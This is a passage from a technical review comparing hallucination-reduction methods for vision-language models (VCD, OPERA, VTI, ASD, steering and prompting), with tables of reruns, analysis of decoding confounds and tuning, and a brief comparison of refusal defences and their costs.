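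OPERA uses beam search, which extends several partial captions in parallel and keeps the best. For each recent token, it scales up the attention weights from later tokens and multiplies them together. For example, a full stop with scaled weights of 2, 2 and 2 has a product of 8, while a word with weights of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 has a product of 0.5. OPERA subtracts a multiple of the largest product from the candidate's score. If the same token repeatedly has the largest product, OPERA goes back to it and tries a different next word.

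Huang and colleagues also found that CHAIR scores rose with the number of these summary tokens in the preceding text. This is weak evidence that the tokens cause hallucinations, because later parts of a caption follow more full stops and also tend to contain more hallucinations for other reasons.

### Moving towards degraded images or away from them

VCD moves the model's output away from the one for a degraded image. VTI's visual vectors move the image features towards an average over degraded copies. If the scores were a linear function of the features, $z = Wh$, and both methods used the same degraded features $\bar h$, they would be exact opposites:

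$$\text{VCD: } Wh + a\,(Wh - W\bar h) \qquad \text{VTI: } Wh + \alpha\,(W\bar h - Wh)$$

In a linear decoder, the two corrections would cancel out at equal strengths. But real decoders aren't linear, and VCD uses a noisy copy of the input image, while VTI uses fixed vectors from masked copies of other images. Both methods could therefore help for unrelated reasons.

But there is evidence that VCD's explanation is wrong, at least for yes/no questions. In *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, Yin and colleagues recorded how LLaVA-1.5-7B answers POPE questions when it gets only the noisy image. They give the accuracy $A$ and the share of "yes" answers $Y$. Half of the objects are present, so these determine the two kinds of confirmation:

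$$\text{present objects confirmed} = Y + A - \tfrac12 \qquad \text{absent objects confirmed} = Y - A + \tfrac12$$

| Split | Input or method | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO random | clear image | 76% | 2.1% |
| COCO random | noisy image | 55% | 1.5% |
| COCO random | VCD | 85% | 7.8% |
| GQA adversarial | clear image | 85% | 23% |
| GQA adversarial | noisy image | 63% | 20% |
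| GQA adversarial | VCD | 91% | 35% |

The noisy image was supposed to bring out hallucinations, but the model confirmed slightly fewer absent objects with it. It mostly became more reluctant to say "yes" at all. Moving away from that output therefore makes the model say "yes" more often, including to objects that aren't there. (The banana question is different because the model has to name some colour, so noise can bring out a guess.)

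By the same logic, moving towards degraded images should make a model more cautious. VTI did lower false confirmations on LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, but it also raised correct ones. On Qwen-VL it raised both, as VCD does. Those results also include VTI's textual vectors, so a cleaner test would use the visual vectors alone, once as published and once with the sign reversed. If the reversed vectors produce VCD's pattern, the two methods do steer the model in opposite directions.

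### Where VCD's gains come from

Yin and colleagues attribute VCD's gains on POPE to two effects unrelated to hallucination. One is that VCD pushes the model towards answering "yes". This raised accuracy on the random COCO split, where LLaVA-1.5 answered "yes" too rarely, but lowered it from 80.9% to 78.0% on the adversarial GQA split, where the model already answered "yes" too often. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, VCD raised accuracy on the random COCO split from 86.7% to 89.2%. Adding an instruction to answer "yes" if possible raised it to 90.2%.

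The other effect comes from the plausibility cut-off. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, and "no" is correct. With direct sampling, it answers wrongly about one time in eleven. The cut-off removes "yes" because 8.8 is less than a tenth of 91.2, so the model always answers correctly. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, would also always answer "no", without VCD.

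Yin and colleagues tested the cut-off alone on the three GQA splits with three models. On average, VCD improved on direct sampling by 2.0 points, and the cut-off alone improved on it by 1.4. The cut-off therefore accounts for about 70% of the gain, which is less than the "nearly all" that they claim.

*Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much VCD changed the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" on POPE questions that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered with "yes". A useful correction would lower this gap when the object is absent. VCD raised it by 3.3 on average for absent objects and by 3.6 for present ones, and it pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further towards "yes".

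From the eighth layer on, a linear probe could detect whether the object was present, so the model contained the information needed to do better. But the run with the noisy image retained much of the same information, so subtracting one run from the other largely cancelled it.

Bendre and colleagues then replaced the contrast with a constant that was the same for all 9,000 questions and so contained no information about any image. The best constant raised accuracy from 85.5% to 86.9%, more than VCD or either of the two other contrastive methods they tested. This figure is slightly inflated because they chose the constant using the same questions.

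For captions, there is no balance between "yes" and "no" to correct, and VCD did worse. These are the CHAIR-S scores:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Sampling with the cut-off alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Adding the contrast to the cut-off made captions worse on all three models. The table has no recall scores, so greedy captions might also mention fewer real objects. But greedy decoding did best on LLaVA-Bench too, where a language model grades whole answers.

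### The same objection to steering

Some steering results have the same weakness. Part of the reported gain from DMAS, the method that picks from four stored vectors, seems to come from a change of decoding. The unsteered LLaVA-1.5 scores in its main comparison match those that Leng and colleagues measured with direct sampling. On the adversarial GQA split, the model with DMAS confirmed 86% of the present objects and 23% of the absent ones, but Yin and colleagues got 85% and 23% from the unsteered model with greedy decoding. The prompts may have differed, but the gain on this split could come entirely from no longer sampling.

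The same is true on MME, where the unsteered total in the DMAS paper's main comparison, 565, matches the total Leng and colleagues report for direct sampling on the same four tests.

The evidence for VTI is stronger. Liu and colleagues used beam search for the unsteered model, which is already far less random than direct sampling. A constant shift toward "yes" or "no" also could not produce their POPE result for LLaVA-1.5, because the model improved on both present and absent objects.

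VTI's low POPE baseline is still a problem. Greedy decoding alone averaged 85.5% accuracy in the experiments by Yin and colleagues and by Bendre and colleagues. VTI's 86.5% is only one point higher, and slightly below what Bendre and colleagues achieved with a constant.

The effect on the balance of answers also depends on who ran the test. In the entanglement study's rerun on the popular COCO split, VTI made LLaVA-1.5 confirm fewer objects, both present and absent, which looks much more like the effect of a constant. Steering papers could test this by reporting results for the best constant alongside their own method, which requires no extra model runs.

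### Steering and contrastive decoding combined

Su, Chen and colleagues (2025) put a steering vector inside a contrastive formula in *Activation Steering Decoding*. Their method, ASD, starts from LLaVA-1.5's own captions of 1,000 COCO images. Every token in a sentence that mentions an absent object counts as hallucinated, and every other token as accurate. The steering vector at each layer is the mean activation of the accurate tokens minus that of the hallucinated ones. (The published formula has the labels the wrong way round.)

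At each step, ASD runs the model twice, once steered towards accuracy and once towards hallucination, and combines the scores as VCD does:

$$s(y) = (1+a)\,z_{+}(y) - a\,z_{-}(y)$$

This avoids VCD's main problem, because the second run should hallucinate more by construction and not just see less. Suppose steering changes the scores in proportion to its strength, so that $z_{+} = z + \lambda_{+}g$ and $z_{-} = z - \lambda_{-}g$, where $g$ is the change per unit of strength. Then

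$$s = z + \big[(1+a)\,\lambda_{+} + a\,\lambda_{-}\big]\,g$$

The best strengths in Su and colleagues' search were 0.2 and 0.4. With $a$ = 1, the combination is equivalent to steering once at strength 0.8. Yet ordinary steering with the same vectors lowered accuracy by about 3 points on two of the three POPE image collections at only 0.5. ASD therefore has the advantage that it keeps the activations close to normal and extrapolates on the scores, where this does less damage. Ordinary steering raised accuracy on COCO by at most 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 for ASD.

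The vector probably also captures token position, because hallucinated sentences tend to come late in a caption. Su and colleagues report that a linear probe distinguished the two groups of tokens with 82% accuracy, but they appear to have split the data by token. Tokens from one sentence share a label, so if they ended up in both the training and test sets, the probe's task was easier than it seems.

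On captions, ASD lowered LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S from 51.0% to 40.0% and its CHAIR-I from 14.7% to 11.3%, while recall fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. ASD's advantage was largest after about 80 tokens, where hallucination rose sharply with every method compared. Scores on general tests mostly held steady or rose. MM-Vet, for example, rose from 31.1 to 33.8.

The POPE results are harder to interpret. Su and colleagues give accuracy and F1 but not the share of "yes" answers, which has to come from the other two:

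| Model and images | Present objects confirmed | Absent objects confirmed | Share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, COCO | 92% → 87% | 21% → 11% | 56% → 49% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, GQA | 52% → 75% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 41% |

These figures are approximate because the published scores combine three splits. ASD made one model answer "no" more often and the other answer "yes" more often, which brought both closer to an even balance. A vector that makes a model rely more on the image could have this effect, but so could a constant chosen separately for each model, and the experiments don't include that control.

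### Reruns of the same methods

The table lists scores for VCD, OPERA and VTI from their own papers and others. "Decoding" is the run without any of these methods. The POPE scores are accuracies averaged over the three COCO splits. Higher is better for POPE, and lower is better for CHAIR-S.

| Test | Model | Decoding | Reported by | None | VCD | OPERA | VTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | sampling | Leng and colleagues | 81.4 | 84.7 | – | – |
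| POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | sampling | Su and colleagues | 81.5 | 85.4 | – | – |
| POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | greedy | Su and colleagues | 85.1 | 85.2 | – | – |
| POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | greedy | Yin and colleagues | 85.5 | 85.6 | – | – |
| POPE | LLaVA-1.5 | beam search | Liu and colleagues | 79.8 | 82.3 | 84.2 | 86.5 |
| POPE | Qwen-VL | sampling | Leng and colleagues | 83.7 | 86.7 | – | – |
| POPE | Qwen-VL | greedy | Su and colleagues | 86.4 | 86.4 | – | – |
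| POPE | Qwen-VL | beam search | Liu and colleagues | 83.5 | 84.5 | 84.3 | 85.2 |
| CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5 | beam search | Liu and colleagues | 51.0 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 35.8 |
| CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5 | not stated | Su and colleagues | 51.0 | 47.8 | – | – |
| CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5 | greedy | Yin and colleagues | 21.6 | 25.4 | – | – |
| CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5 | sampling | Bendre and colleagues | 57.4 | 57.2 | – | – |
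| CHAIR-S | LLaVA-1.5 | greedy | entanglement study | 48.8 | – | – | 40.7 |

Other groups reproduce VCD's gain of three to four points on POPE when they use sampling, but the gain nearly disappears with greedy decoding. Su and colleagues found no gain even after tuning VCD's settings.

One small test gives VCD some support. *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports scores on the same four MME tests, but has the model describe the image before it answers. LLaVA-1.5's total was 280 with greedy decoding, 302 with VCD and 282 with OPERA. For MiniGPT-4 the totals were 292, 295 and 228, so OPERA did considerably worse than greedy decoding. Each result comes from only 120 samples.

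VTI reduced hallucination in every rerun of the captioning tests, but by varying amounts. LLaVA-1.5's CHAIR-S fell by 15 points in the original paper, 8 in the entanglement study and 17 in the tests by Alvi and colleagues. In the tests by Alvi and colleagues, however, the share of mentioned objects that were false didn't improve. The side effects were also larger in the reruns. LLaVA-1.5's captions became about 19% shorter in both captioning reruns, compared with 8% in the original paper, and Wu and colleagues measured a large drop in Qwen2.5-VL's MM-Vet score.

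All the reruns of VTI come from researchers proposing a rival method. Two groups with no method of their own to promote have critically examined VCD, and one of them, Bendre and colleagues, included two models from 2025. Neither group tested steering, so there is still no comparable check of VTI or its successors.

### Tuning

Liu and colleagues tried ten values for each of VTI's two steering strengths, or 100 combinations, but ran VCD and OPERA with their published settings, which favours VTI.

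The first is luck. With 500 captions and a CHAIR-S of 36%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.36 \times 0.64}{500}} \approx 0.021$$

If 100 settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best would look about 2.5 standard errors, or five points, better than it is. The real figure must be smaller, because all the settings are tested on the same images. VTI leads OPERA by 11 points on captions, so luck in choosing a setting can't explain the lead. For captions, Liu and colleagues also chose steering strengths that kept the length similar, which isn't the same as picking the lowest score.

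The baselines might have improved with tuning too. When Bendre and colleagues raised VCD's cut-off from 0.1 to 0.2, its CHAIR-S fell from 28.8% to 25.1% on Qwen2.5-VL, but by only one point on LLaVA-1.5. A single setting can therefore change a score by several points, which is more than VTI's lead over OPERA on POPE (2.3 points on LLaVA-1.5 and 0.9 on Qwen-VL).

ASD has a similar problem. Its 88.0% on POPE is the best result from a search over 36 pairs of strengths, and the search apparently used the same questions as the reported score.

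### Prompting

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for text-only models, compared ways of making Gemma 2 models include a given concept in their answers. Prompting did better overall than all the steering methods, including differences in means and sparse autoencoders.

This may not carry over to hallucination. A model can follow an instruction like "talk about bridges", but "don't mention absent objects" only helps if the model can tell which objects are absent. In Gan and colleagues' experiments on spatial questions, prompts did worse than steering.

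Still, prompts affect both main tests. The instruction to answer "yes" moved POPE accuracy by up to 3.5 points, and Li and colleagues found that rewording a request for a caption changed the original LLaVA's CHAIR-I by more than eight points. Neither VTI's main comparison nor ASD's includes a prompt that asks the model to mention only what it can clearly see, though this would be the easiest baseline to run.

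For refusal, prompting ought to be a stronger rival, because the desired behaviour is easy to put into words. The ShiftDC and ASTRA experiments between them use three defences that need no access to activations:

- Self-reminder adds text to the request that reminds the model to answer responsibly.
- AdaShield adds a defence prompt that tells the model to check the image and the request for harmful content before answering.
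- ECSO asks the model to check its own answer. If the model judges the answer unsafe, ECSO replaces the image with a caption and has the model answer again from text alone.

Zou and colleagues found that a defensive prompt moves the activations of both safe and unsafe inputs towards "unsafe". A prompt added to every request therefore has much the same fault as a steering vector without a gate, even if it includes an instruction to distinguish safe inputs from unsafe ones. In the SafeSteer experiments, a safety prefix on every answer cut LLaVA-1.5's MM-Vet score by two thirds, and a classifier gate avoided nearly all of that loss.

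ECSO also intervenes selectively, only after the model has judged its own answer unsafe. On typographic MM-SafetyBench images, ShiftDC's attack success rate was only about three points lower than ECSO's. That difference alone hardly justifies modifying activations, especially since both methods depend on the caption.

### Cost and access

Huang's (2026) review, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, groups methods by what they change and compares the access they need. Methods that edit the input or revise a draft can work through a text interface. Contrastive methods need the model's token scores, and steering needs access to its activations.

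| Method | Access needed | Extra work for each answer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | text interface | a slightly longer input |
| ECSO | text interface | a check, and sometimes a caption and a second answer |
| VCD | token scores | a second run of the model for every token |
| OPERA | token scores and attention weights | several captions in parallel, with some rewriting |
| VTI | activations in the encoder and decoder | vector additions |
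| ASD | activations and token scores | two steered runs in place of one ordinary run |

Once the vectors are computed, steering with fixed vectors takes far less computation than the other methods here, except prompting. In LLaVA-1.5-7B's decoder, adding one vector of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers takes about 131,000 additions per token, while running a 7-billion-parameter model itself takes roughly 14 billion operations per token.

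How much a second run slows generation depends on how busy the hardware is. When Su and colleagues batched ASD's two runs, the time for 100 tokens rose 12%, from 2.21 to 2.47 seconds. For 20 tokens, it rose 19%. TLVS, which also runs the model twice per token, took about twice as long. Batching works well when a GPU handles one request at a time and has spare capacity, and VCD could also batch its runs under those conditions. A busy server has no spare capacity, so a second run takes the place of another user's request.

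Access matters more than speed for many users. People who use a commercial model through its public interface usually can't read or change its activations, so only the company that runs the model and people who use open models can steer. Those who can steer can also add a prompt, so it would be more useful for them to compare a good prompt alone with the same prompt plus a steering vector.
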